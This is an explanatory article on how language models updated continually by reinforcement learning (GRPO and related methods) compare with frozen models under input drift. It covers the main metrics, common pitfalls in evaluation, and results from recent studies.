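# Robustness of language models to changing inputs after continued reinforcement-learning updates

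## How a deployed model is updated by reinforcement learning, and how its inputs drift

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, then train it further in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model imitates given answers; preference fine-tuning, where it learns from human judgements of its answers; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning generally, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score, and training adjusts the weights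 to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Developers usually stop training a language model once they release it. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) uses the term "train-then-fix" for freezing a model at release and retraining it once the world has changed and its performance has dropped. According to the paper, most language-model providers train on static datasets and release a new model every few months. A few systems keep learning while people use them. The question is whether a model that keeps receiving reinforcement-learning updates handles changing inputs better or worse than the same model with its weights frozen.

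Updating a deployed model can help it keep up with a changing world, but can also damage abilities that a frozen model would keep. Behdin and colleagues distinguish continual learning problems from continual learning solutions. The changing world is the problem. Continued training is the solution, but it leaves neural networks prone to forgetting (losing performance on earlier tasks) and loss of plasticity (losing the ability to learn new ones). A frozen model faces only the changing world, while an updated model also faces these side effects, so updating helps overall only if the gains from tracking the world outweigh the losses from further training.

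A model is "frozen" if its weights stay fixed, even if its memory grows. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how agent systems now store much of what they learn in a "harness" around the model: memory banks, libraries of reusable skills, prompts and rule files that people or software keep revising.

### One update, step by step

A common update method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training an open model on mathematics.

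1. A batch of prompts arrives. For DeepSeekMath these came from a pool of about 144,000 school and competition maths questions. In a live product they would be users' requests.
2. The current model writes a group of different responses to each prompt. DeepSeekMath used 64 per question.
3. Each response gets a reward. The score can come from a program that checks the answer, from a reward model (a second model that predicts how good a response is), or from what a user does next, such as accepting or ignoring a suggestion.
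4. The algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, a measure of how much better that response did than the others in its group.
5. An optimizer changes the weights so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.
6. The developer saves the new weights as a checkpoint and, if the model is live, starts serving it. The next batch of responses comes from the new version.

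Researchers call the model in this loop a policy because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting weights that the model uses for all prompts, rather than by storing each new fact separately. Most of the hazards of updating arise because adjusting the weights to improve one answer can also change the others.

Training is on-policy when the responses come from the current model. In practice, this is only approximately true. GRPO samples from a copy of the policy and may then take several optimization steps on the same batch, during which the policy moves away from the copy. Lambert notes that most algorithms in this family are derived as on-policy methods but are slightly off-policy in use. To correct for the mismatch, the objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one and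 clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the favoured direction, this term stops pushing it further. Clipping restrains the update from each batch, but it does not limit how far the model can move over many batches.

### Imitating answers and reinforcing them

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two training objectives next to each other. With x for the prompt, y for the response, π(y | x) for the probability the model gives that response, and E for an average over examples, they are:

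SFT loss = −E[ log π(y | x) ], where y comes from a fixed set of supplied answers

Policy-gradient loss = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], where y comes from the model itself

Training lowers the loss in both cases, and A is the advantage from step 4. The formulas look nearly identical, but they differ in whose answers the model trains on and in whether training makes bad answers less likely.

Suppose a model usually answers "What is 17 × 6?" by working out 10 × 6 and 7 × 6 and adding them, but the supplied answer is just "102". SFT pulls the model toward the bare number even though its own method already works. Policy-gradient training scores the worked answer as correct and makes it more likely. Because the model can keep its own method, it may need to change much less.

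Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives every example a weight of one. It lowers the probability of a wrong answer only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one and the supplied answer's probability rises. In the policy-gradient loss, the advantage A can be negative, in which case the optimizer lowers the probability of that response directly.

Comparisons of RL with SFT often combine two separate features, which are whether the model trains on its own answers and whether training penalizes bad answers. A method that Shenfeld and colleagues call 1–0 Reinforce has only the first feature, since it samples from the current model and gives correct responses a weight of 1 and incorrect ones 0. SimPO, which they also use, has only the second, since it penalizes bad answers but takes its answers from another source. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, as *DeepSeekMath* describes it, is an intermediate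 case in which the SFT model generates answers once, a filter keeps the correct ones, and the model trains on those. The online version samples new answers from the current model throughout training. Claims that reinforcement learning is gentler on a model than imitation therefore need to specify which feature is responsible, and comparing GRPO with SFT isn't enough to determine that.

### The group-relative advantage

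Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, about the size of the first, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops it and uses the group as its own yardstick. For response i:

advantage of i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a question four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives an advantage of about 1.73 for the correct response and about −0.58 for each wrong one. The basic form of GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage, so any sensible steps in a wrong answer also get about −0.58.

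Those figures follow the convention in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Dividing by the group size minus one, as statisticians often do for samples, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the same rewards. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this choice, and adds a small constant to the denominator because the standard deviation is zero when all rewards are equal.

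If all four responses are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing through the reward. GRPO therefore learns only from prompts the model gets right only some of the time, and the set of such prompts changes as the inputs drift. If the model always fails on a new kind of question, it learns nothing from the rewards on those questions.

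Dividing by the standard deviation also has critics. If only one of 64 responses is correct, it gets an advantage of about 7.9, whereas if 32 are correct, each gets an advantage of 1. Lambert describes this as a bias toward questions with nearly uniform results, and discusses a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but skips the division. Hard questions with one lucky success then count for less, though they may be the ones worth learning from.

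### Measuring how far a model has moved

To say that updates have carried a model away from its starting point, one needs a measure of how far apart two policies are. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same set of responses:

KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over all responses y of P(y) · log( P(y) ÷ Q(y) )

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change its value, so it is not a true distance. Each response's term in the sum is weighted by its probability under P, so responses with zero probability under P add nothing, however probable they are under Q.

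KL(start ‖ new) is sensitive to responses the model has dropped, and KL(new ‖ start) to responses it has taken up. For example, suppose a starting model gives lengths in metres half the time and in feet the other half, and after some updates it uses metres 99% of the time. With natural logarithms, KL(start ‖ new) is about 1.61 and KL(new ‖ start) about 0.64. If the new model stops using feet entirely, KL(start ‖ new) becomes infinite, while KL(new ‖ start) rises only to 0.69. If the model instead starts at 99% metres and ends at half and half, the values 1.61 and 0.64 are swapped.

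The terms "forward" and "reverse" KL do not always refer to the same pair of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(start ‖ new) "forward" and KL(new ‖ start) "reverse". Lambert also uses "reverse" for KL(new ‖ reference), but later in the same chapter he applies both terms to a trained model and its ideal target, neither of which is the starting model. It is safer to write out the two distributions in order. For a language model, the divergence is also an average over prompts, and a model can have changed a lot on maths questions and hardly at all on letter-writing.

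KL divergence can also be used as a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model. The original form of GRPO subtracts a multiple of KL(new ‖ reference) from the objective, with a multiplier of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The reference is usually the model before reinforcement learning, though it can be a later checkpoint. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of every round. The penalty then discourages large changes within a round, but changes can still accumulate without limit over many rounds.

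### Three ways the inputs change

Input drift is any change over time in what people ask or in what counts as a right answer. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) give the standard decomposition of the joint distribution into the product of P(X), how often each input occurs, and P(y | X), how the right answer depends on the input. Either factor can change alone, or both can change at once, which they say is common in real applications.

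One kind of drift changes the prompts a model receives but not the correct answers to them. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives the example of a business whose customer base shifts toward different demographic groups. Similarly, a language model used as a tax assistant might get most of its questions from salaried employees and then become popular with freelancers, who ask different questions about the same tax code. Domain shift, where new kinds of task arrive, mostly falls in this category. The literature calls this kind of drift "virtual" because the correct mapping from question to answer stays the same, but the model may never have learned the part of the mapping that the new questions require.

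The prompts can also stay the same while the correct answers change. For example, the answer to "What is the top rate of income tax?" changes when a budget sets a new rate. Most temporal drift, in which the task stays constant but the facts or patterns behind it change, is of this kind. The old training data is now wrong, and a model that still follows it will be wrong too. A change of standards has much the same effect. If the company behind the tax assistant decides that it should no longer recommend specific investments, answers that used to be good become bad, even though nothing in the outside world has changed. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) calls this criterion drift and treats its effect on learning as the same as that of a real change in the answers.

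Finally, the model can cause its own inputs to change. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the examples of traffic forecasts, which send drivers onto other roads, and recommendations, which shape what people come to like. If users find that the tax assistant handles simple returns well, they start bringing it complicated ones, and the average question gets harder. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) writes the input distribution as D(θ) because it depends on the deployed model's weights θ, and describes a cycle in which developers optimize the model, deploy it, and then face a shifted distribution. A frozen model can also cause such a shift, but its weights stay fixed while users adjust. Every update to a live model may make them adjust again. The usual response is to retrain often, but *Performative Prediction* proposes aiming for an equilibrium, where the model is already the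 best one for the inputs it brings about.

Timing matters in all three cases. Lu and colleagues distinguish sudden, gradual and incremental change from recurring change, such as the yearly return of tax season. Recurring drift is especially a problem for an updated model. If updates over the winter overwrote the skills it had last spring, it has to learn them again, while a frozen model would still have them.

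### How often the updates come

The phrase "continued reinforcement learning" covers at least three timetables, and evidence from one does not carry over automatically to the others.

In one setup, researchers train the model in a single long run on a fixed pool of prompts and test checkpoints along the way. The inputs drift only in the sense that the tests differ from the training set. DeepSeekMath's main run used this setup.

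A model can also be trained on a sequence of tasks, such as maths, then chemistry, then using software tools, and tested after each stage on everything learned so far. Hou and colleagues present this as the classical form of continual learning. Data from earlier tasks is gone or only partly available, and the model should do well on the new task without getting worse on the old ones. Commercial post-training looks somewhat similar, since a model typically goes through supervised fine-tuning and then one or more rounds of reinforcement learning, and later versions may repeat the process.

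The remaining timetable is continuous updating on live traffic, where users' reactions supply the reward and new checkpoints are released within hours, as with the code-completion system Cursor Tab. The on-policy requirement is especially demanding here. Behdin and colleagues point out that feedback collected before a weight update comes from an older model and gives a less accurate direction for the next update, so the developer has to keep deploying new checkpoints and quickly collecting feedback on them.

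Published experiments mostly study a long training run or a short sequence of tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, train a 3-billion-parameter open model on one new task at a time and then test its older abilities. These designs are cheap, repeatable, and allow a clean comparison with the starting model. But because they fix the prompts and correct answers in advance, they mainly reproduce drift in which new questions arrive and old answers stay correct. Studying changed facts requires datasets built for that purpose. The experiments also don't reproduce drift that the model itself causes, because its outputs have no effect on a fixed set of questions.

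## Measuring an updated model against one left unchanged

Suppose a frozen model gets 60% of familiar questions and 50% of shifted ones right, while an updated version of the same model gets 80% and 60%. The frozen model is more robust in the sense that its accuracy drops 10 points when the inputs shift, while the updated model's drops 20. But the updated model is still the better choice for shifted questions, because its accuracy on them is 10 points higher.

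The first comparison uses the robustness drop, one model's accuracy on familiar inputs minus its accuracy on shifted ones. The second uses the gain over the frozen model, the difference between the two models on the same inputs. Simple arithmetic links them:

updated model's drop − frozen model's drop = gain on familiar inputs − gain on shifted inputs

A larger drop therefore means only that updating helped more on familiar inputs than on shifted ones. Updating has harmed performance on shifted inputs only if the updated model scores lower on them than the unchanged model does.

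Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) faced the same ambiguity when they tested 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They define "effective robustness" as a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy predicted from its score on standard images, using a curve fitted to 78 ordinary models. "Relative robustness" is the model's accuracy on shifted images minus that of the same model without the intervention, which corresponds to the gain over the frozen model. The two measures can disagree. On a test of near-identical video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial changes to images scored 6.7 points above the curve on average, but among ResNet-50 networks this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points.

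The updated model's gain over the unchanged one matters more when choosing which to deploy. The drop in accuracy on shifted inputs matters to someone who relies on a published accuracy figure and can't tell when the inputs have shifted. A user who expects 80% accuracy and gets 60% is further off than one who expects 60% and gets 50%.

### The accuracy matrix

When inputs arrive in stages, the comparison needs more than one pair of scores. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed testing the model on every stage after every update and recording the results in a matrix, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on stage j after update i. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a Berkeley study that applies the matrix to language models, adds a row 0 for the frozen model, which is the model before any update.

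Here is an invented example with three stages, in percent:

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model (row 0) | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| After update 1 | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| After update 2 | 65 | 60 | 38 |
| After update 3 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

Backward transfer measures what later updates do to earlier stages. For each stage except the last, take the final accuracy and subtract the accuracy right after training on that stage, then average. With K stages:

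backward transfer = average over k = 1, …, K−1 of [ R(K, k) − R(k, k) ]

In the example this is ((60 − 70) + (55 − 60)) ÷ 2 = −7.5. A negative value means forgetting.

Forward transfer measures what earlier updates do for a stage the model has not trained on yet:

forward transfer = average over k = 2, …, K of [ R(k−1, k) − R(0, k) ]

This gives ((45 − 40) + (38 − 30)) ÷ 2 = +6.5.

A reader who saw only the −7.5 might conclude that updating had hurt the model. Yet the final model beats the frozen one on every stage, by 10, 15 and 20 points. Splitting each of those gains by when it arose shows why:

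| Change in accuracy | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the stage | 0 | +5 | +8 |
| During training on the stage | +20 | +15 | +12 |
| During later training | −10 | −5 | 0 |
| Final model minus frozen model | +10 | +15 | +20 |

Forward transfer is the average of the first row, and backward transfer is the average of the third, both excluding stages where the value is zero by definition. Neither includes the second row, which contains most of the improvement.

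Forgetting is therefore a different finding from doing worse than the frozen model. The example model forgot 10 points on stage 1, but it would have had to forget more than 20 to end up worse than the frozen model. Forgetting shows how much more a better training method might have kept, but not whether updating was a mistake. A frozen model always has a backward transfer of exactly zero, because it learns nothing new that it could forget. In one of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's tests, on rotated images of digits, a separate small network for each task forgot nothing but averaged 56% accuracy, compared with 86% for their own method.

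Published transfer figures are also hard to compare because researchers use the same names for different formulas. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer subtracts the accuracy of a randomly initialized network. For a pretrained language model, that would count everything learned in pretraining as an effect of the updates. *FreeMOCA* (2026), on detecting malicious code, averages the raw accuracies on future stages without subtracting a baseline, which would change the example's +6.5 to 37.7. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), on images, does the same for backward transfer, which would change −7.5 to 60.

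Even a well-defined average can hide changes on individual questions. A model could score 70% before and after an update even though it went from right to wrong on a tenth of the questions and from wrong to right on another tenth. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another, and they count the two kinds of change separately.

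Some answers change from right to wrong after an update purely by chance. Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question and guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. If it scores 70%, about 10 of those points come from lucky guesses. If it guesses afresh after an update and scores 70% again, about 7.5% of all questions will go from right to wrong by chance, so Harmon and colleagues subtract that amount. They also caution that a new wrong answer may mean the knowledge is harder to bring out rather than gone. The Berkeley study gives zero to any answer in the wrong format, so a model that picks up a new answer style can seem to forget the subject. Hou and colleagues describe evidence of such "spurious forgetting", where part of the measured loss is recoverable.

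### What to compare the updated model with

Comparing an updated model only with an unchanged one shows whether updating helped, but not whether the weights had to change, since a frozen model can also improve if it gets a memory or a better prompt. If updating the weights added 10 points and giving the frozen model a page of notes added 9, the case for updating the weights would be weak. *Learning on the Job* (2026) compares frozen agents that build a memory from feedback during deployment with the same agents without one.

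The memory baseline also has to be strong. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sequences of related problems, such as questions about an unfamiliar database. It ran each system once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every problem, then measured the difference in score. Keeping the whole history in the prompt worked best. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this closed 25.4% of the gap between the fresh-start score and the maximum. With GPT-5.4, it closed 20.1% for about $18 per run, while a more elaborate system that maintains a written playbook closed 8.6% for about $63. An updated model that beats the playbook may therefore still do worse than a model given the full history. The paper didn't test any systems that update their weights, so its results don't show which would do better.

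Their results also show why evaluations should report accuracy as well as gain. When each model kept its own notepad, Sonnet 4.6 gained far more from experience than GPT-5.4 (18.2% against 7.8%) but ended with a lower normalized reward (3.5% against 8.0%).

Comparing the updated model with one trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same data tests whether reinforcement learning itself made the difference. If SFT does as well, the benefit came from the new data. However, the two methods can still differ in other training settings. In the Berkeley study's test of new domains, both made one pass over 500 examples per stage, but SFT used a tenth of GRPO's learning rate because the model collapsed at the higher rate.

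Comparing a frequently updated model with one that is periodically retrained, the "train-then-fix" approach, tests whether frequent updates are worthwhile. Learning tasks in sequence can lower accuracy. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, the same small network averaged 53% accuracy after learning 20 digit-rotation tasks one by one and 83% after training on all of them shuffled together. But a periodically retrained model is out of date between rounds, and the developer has to keep the old data. A fair comparison therefore averages accuracy over the whole period, including the weeks just before each retraining.

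Comparing a model with its previous checkpoint is the natural way to decide whether to release the latest update, but it can miss slow decline. If each of ten updates lowers the score on an older task by half a point, each may look harmless, but the model ends up 5 points worse on that task than when it started.

### Testing on each batch before training on it

A developer who trains on live data can use each new batch twice, first as a test and then as training data. *The CLEAR Benchmark* calls this the streaming protocol. Because old test sets become training sets, the benchmark reports accuracy only on batches the model has not trained on yet.

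In the accuracy matrix, the entries R(k−1, k) are the scores on the next batch. The updated model scores 45 on stage 2 and 38 on stage 3 before training on each, against 40 and 30 for the frozen model. With the frozen model in row 0, forward transfer is the average of these gains, 6.5. Next-batch scores are close to what users experience, since today's questions go to a model trained on yesterday's. The bottom row of the matrix shows how well the final model would do if the old inputs came back.

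Testing a model on the batch it was just trained on can miss a complete failure to generalize. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an example using prompts labelled with a year. The model has a mixture of behaviours, each of which consists of answering questions up to a cutoff year and refusing later ones. The 2024 cutoff dominates after the initial fine-tuning, the 2025 cutoff after one round of reinforcement learning, and the 2026 cutoff after another. At each stage, the model would do well on a test from the latest training year but refuse most questions from the following year. The year labels make the example artificial, but the same testing mistake is easy to make with real data.

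Asawa and colleagues use a similar idea to separate old knowledge from new. After the environment changes, they measure the gain on the first problem separately from the gain on later ones. The system has no feedback on the new version before the first problem, so the gain there shows how much of the earlier experience carried over.

### What can make the comparison unfair

Training produces many checkpoints, and picking the one with the best test score makes the updated model look better than it is. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 60% and each takes its own test of 100 questions. The best of them will score about 67% on average, by luck. The frozen model gets no such boost because there's only one of it. The real inflation is usually smaller, since checkpoints tested on the same questions make many of the same mistakes.

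*Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), which rechecks reported gains in another area of machine learning, recommends making every such choice on separate validation data. Researchers don't always do this. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) evaluated several strengths for a trained component, released the model with the selected one, and openly describes the choice as based on evaluation. The Berkeley study carries forward the checkpoint that does best on the current task, and lists only training and validation questions for each task. If the questions used to select the checkpoint also supply the reported scores, selection inflates R(k, k), the accuracy right after training, and makes later forgetting look worse than it is.

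Test questions can also leak into training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) names this contamination as one of three reasons to doubt many headline gains from RLVR. The risk grows when a model trains on live traffic, because users may paste in benchmark questions that the frozen model never saw. Testing the model on each new batch before training on it helps, but only if the developer removes questions from the new batch that nearly copy those in earlier batches.

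If a shifted test set is harder than the original, every model's accuracy falls, and the robustness drop mixes the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the questions. Taori and colleagues addressed this by using images that people had carefully checked, and they cite evidence that humans do about equally well on the original ImageNet test and one of its replications. Comparing two models on the same questions also helps, because the difficulty affects both, but it can't correct a biased choice of questions. One of the datasets Taori and colleagues used, ImageNet-A, consists of images that a ResNet-50 network had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger ones. Similarly, a shifted set made from a frozen language model's mistakes would make almost any changed model appear to improve on it.

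Bad questions can distort the result in other ways. In the Berkeley study, two methods appeared to cause a loss of unchanged facts, but most of it disappeared after the researchers filtered the questions and gave partial credit.

Spending more effort on the updated model than on the frozen one is probably the easiest way to get a misleading gain. *The Hidden Costs* lists mismatched budgets between the trained model and the baseline as another of its three problems. If the updated model gets eight attempts at a question, the frozen one should too, and the same goes for time spent on prompts and settings. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models. They found that most had under-reported the accuracy of the model before training. In several cases, the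 trained model did worse than a properly evaluated frozen one. Better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce the same improvement without changing the weights.

A commenter objected to one of their examples, a paper that reported 49% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, where other evaluations found about 64%. The commenter pointed out that the settings behind the higher score might have raised the trained model's score as well, and nobody had checked. The authors agreed that rerunning everything would be ideal but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released their trained models. Those gains are therefore unproven, but they haven't been shown to be false. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated several recent claims under one standard setup, and many of the gains didn't hold up well against well-tuned baselines.

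The problem is worst when the baseline is a raw pretrained model. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) notes that such a model is trained to continue text plausibly, so a wrong answer may be a plausible continuation rather than its best attempt at a correct one. A model already used as an assistant is a fairer baseline because it has learned to answer questions.

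Relying on few training runs is another weakness. Training involves random choices, fixed by a number called the seed, and the results can depend heavily on it. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the paper tested. The seed mattered less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), where reinforcement learning on code gave standard deviations of no more than about half a point across three seeds with a 32-billion-parameter model, and about 0.7 to 1 point with a 7-billion-parameter model. Because the noise varies so much between setups, it is hard to judge from a single run how far to trust its result.

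Small test sets add more noise. The Berkeley study's domain tests have between 50 and 128 questions each. At 60% accuracy, the standard error from the choice of questions is about 7 percentage points with 50 questions and 4 with 128. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores. But finding no significant difference in a small study doesn't show that the two models are equally good, as *Big Claims, Small Margins* also warns.

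In a live test, the control group may also be receiving updates. Companies compare versions by sending some users to a new model and the rest to the current one, as in A/B tests at Cursor. The current model is usually the product of earlier updates, so the test measures the effect of the latest change, not the total effect of all the changes so far. Measuring the total effect would require keeping some users on the original weights throughout, which would leave them with an older model. The company would also have to keep the two groups' prompts, tools and memory the same, or the comparison would include the effects of changes to those.

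## Keeping up with new domains, changed facts and noisy trends

A frozen model can't learn from the feedback it keeps receiving, such as whether users accept its suggestions or whether its code passes their tests. Behdin and colleagues use the term "measurable deployment" for settings where a system is too limited to act perfectly in its environment but a reward signal measures its performance. They argue that a system in such a setting should never stop learning. The argument doesn't apply to a checkers program that has already solved the game, or to a system whose developer has no reliable reward.

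Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change after a system is released: the system's own effect on its environment, outside changes such as wear on a machine, new goals set by the people in charge, and situations that training never covered. They consider such novelty inevitable because the world is much more varied than any finite training phase.

The researchers' own experiment is a toy problem in which a small learning program has to swing a rod upright by applying torque at its hinge. In one version the hinge gradually rusts, so old movements become too weak. The researchers saved a copy of the policy every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without updates. The frozen copies eventually matched the program that kept learning when the hinge was clean, but they got worse when it rusted, while the program that kept learning stayed close to its best. The same trend appeared across 30 runs.

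The experiment leaves out most of what makes updating a language model risky. The reward is exact, and friction generally rises, so the program never needs its low-friction skills again. The program is also a simple linear learner rather than a large neural network. The experiment shows that a fixed policy can fail when its environment changes, but it doesn't show that updating a language model does more good than harm.

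The main alternative to updating a model's weights is to put more information in its context window, the text it can take in at once. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, argues against relying on this approach. The case for it is that new employees often need six months to become productive, so a model that could hold six months of work in its context window might learn a job with no change to its weights. The essay objects that a store which grows with every user doesn't scale, and that compressing experience into weights helps a learner generalize. Behdin and colleagues accept that context can serve as a form of continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited window lets a model work out which of its past actions earned a reward.

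### Eight ways to update one model

Which side is right may depend on what changes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests several kinds of change with one protocol. The Berkeley researchers started every method from Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched off. In the three settings below, they put each method through the same stages in the same order and recorded an accuracy matrix.

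| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The system prompt, which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests |
| ACE | A written playbook placed before the prompt |
| SFT | All weights, by imitating supplied answers |
| SDFT | All weights, by imitating a teacher, here the model from the previous stage |
| GRPO | All weights, by rewarding the model's own answers |
| SDPO | All weights, by a method that the paper describes inconsistently |
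| Cartridges | A small learned memory block; the model's weights stay frozen |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, for each input |

Training was short. The four methods that update all the weights made about 16 updates per stage, using 500 examples in batches of 32. GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt.

### Three unrelated domains

The domain test began with calling software tools, moved on to numerical questions about company finances, and ended with multiple-choice biology questions. The tasks had little in common, and each required its own answer format.

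GEPA quickly improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE showed the same pattern, but milder. Neither method changes the model's weights, so freezing the weights doesn't by itself protect old skills. A prompt rewritten for biology may no longer contain the advice that helped with finance. Cartridges and In-place TTT were steadier but learned little.

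SDFT and SDPO both finished above the frozen model on finance and biology, and scored about 55–60% on tool use. The researchers plot GRPO's scores without giving the numbers, but they say SDFT was the only method to finish at or above the frozen model on all three tasks, so GRPO must have ended below it on at least one. The shortfall could be small, because a single question on the 50-question tool-use test changes the score by 2 points.

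GRPO can learn such tasks when trained on one at a time. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on tool use and biology, with questions from the same two sources, in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Within five hours, GRPO raised the model's best score from 57.5% to 67.7% on tool use and from 30.8% to 59.9% on biology. After one hour, the biology score had reached only 35.1%. A variant with one weight update per batch of samples reached 49.8% on biology in that first hour, but did not improve further. Each Berkeley stage took at most an hour, though on more hardware. GRPO's weak result in the chain may therefore reflect too little training as well as interference between tasks.

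The SDPO result is harder to interpret because it isn't clear which method the researchers ran. Hübotter and colleagues use the name for self-distillation policy optimization. The model first answers a question. It then sees the question again with feedback, such as an error message or a correct solution, and recomputes how probable each token of its original answer is. With x for the question, f for the feedback and y for the answer, the advantage of token t is:

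advantage of token t = log( π(yₜ | x, f, earlier tokens) ÷ π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) )

If the feedback makes a token look like a mistake, the token's probability falls and its advantage is negative. Unlike GRPO, SDPO can therefore identify the step that went wrong.

The Berkeley researchers cite that work and discuss SDPO as a self-distillation method, but they also define it as "sequential DPO". DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which differs from learning from written feedback on each token. In the main text, the model from the previous stage generates both answers, while the appendix describes pairs of high- and low-scoring responses and a frozen reference model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which compares GRPO and SDPO on another chain of tasks, treats SDPO as self-distillation. Until the Berkeley researchers clarify their description,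 their SDPO scores are weak evidence about either technique, but this problem doesn't affect their GRPO scores.

### Facts that change from month to month

When a fact changes, the model should replace the old answer without disturbing its other knowledge. The researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. Each pair of neighbouring copies gave them 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing. To check whether training damaged other knowledge, they used a further 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout and never appeared in training. The questions were terse, such as "São Paulo twinned administrative body", to which the model should answer "Buenos Aires".

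To score an answer, they compared its words with those of the correct one:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model produced. If the model answers "City of Buenos Aires" and the correct answer is "Buenos Aires", P is 2/4 and R is 2/2, so F1 is about 0.67. An answer counted as right if its F1 was at least 0.5, and the final score was the share of right answers over eight attempts per question.

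GRPO scored 1.6 points above the frozen model on average. Its best gain was 6.2 points, from December to January, the largest of any method that updates the weights. It also didn't gain on changed facts while losing on stable ones, whereas SDFT's score on stable facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA did best on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last month, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. The researchers say that the reward for GEPA's optimizer was computed on the validation set, so part of its lead may come from tuning on the test questions.

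GRPO's average gain of 1.6 points depends on one month, in which it gained 6.2 points. If 1.6 is the plain average of the three months, the other two total −1.4 points, so GRPO averaged about 0.7 points worse than the frozen model in those months. With 50 test questions, 6.2 points is about three questions.

Many Wikipedia edits only reformat an entry or reorder a list, so the researchers also built a cleaner version of the test. They kept relations with a single checkable answer, used a language model to filter out cosmetic changes, rewrote the questions and gave partial credit. GRPO's score now dipped in the middle of the chain and reached about 0.22 on the January-to-February changes, while stable facts were unaffected. SDPO also reached 0.22, compared with 0.17 for the frozen model. SFT and SDFT stayed close to the frozen model throughout.

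This is better evidence that GRPO can pick up some changed facts without disturbing others. But GRPO's gain moved from the middle of the chain to the end, and the researchers report results from only one random seed. With a score of 0.22, the updated model still got most of the changed facts wrong.

One likely reason is that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a prompt when all its samples are wrong. A new answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of appearing at least once in eight samples, compared with 83% for an answer it gives 20% of the time. GRPO is therefore better suited to moving a model from an outdated answer to one it already sometimes gives than to teaching it a name it has never seen.

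It's also unclear what the models learned. The paper lists separate numbers of facts for training and testing but doesn't state whether the two sets overlap. If they don't, the gain can't come from memorizing the tested changes and more likely reflects better guessing or a better match to the expected answer style.

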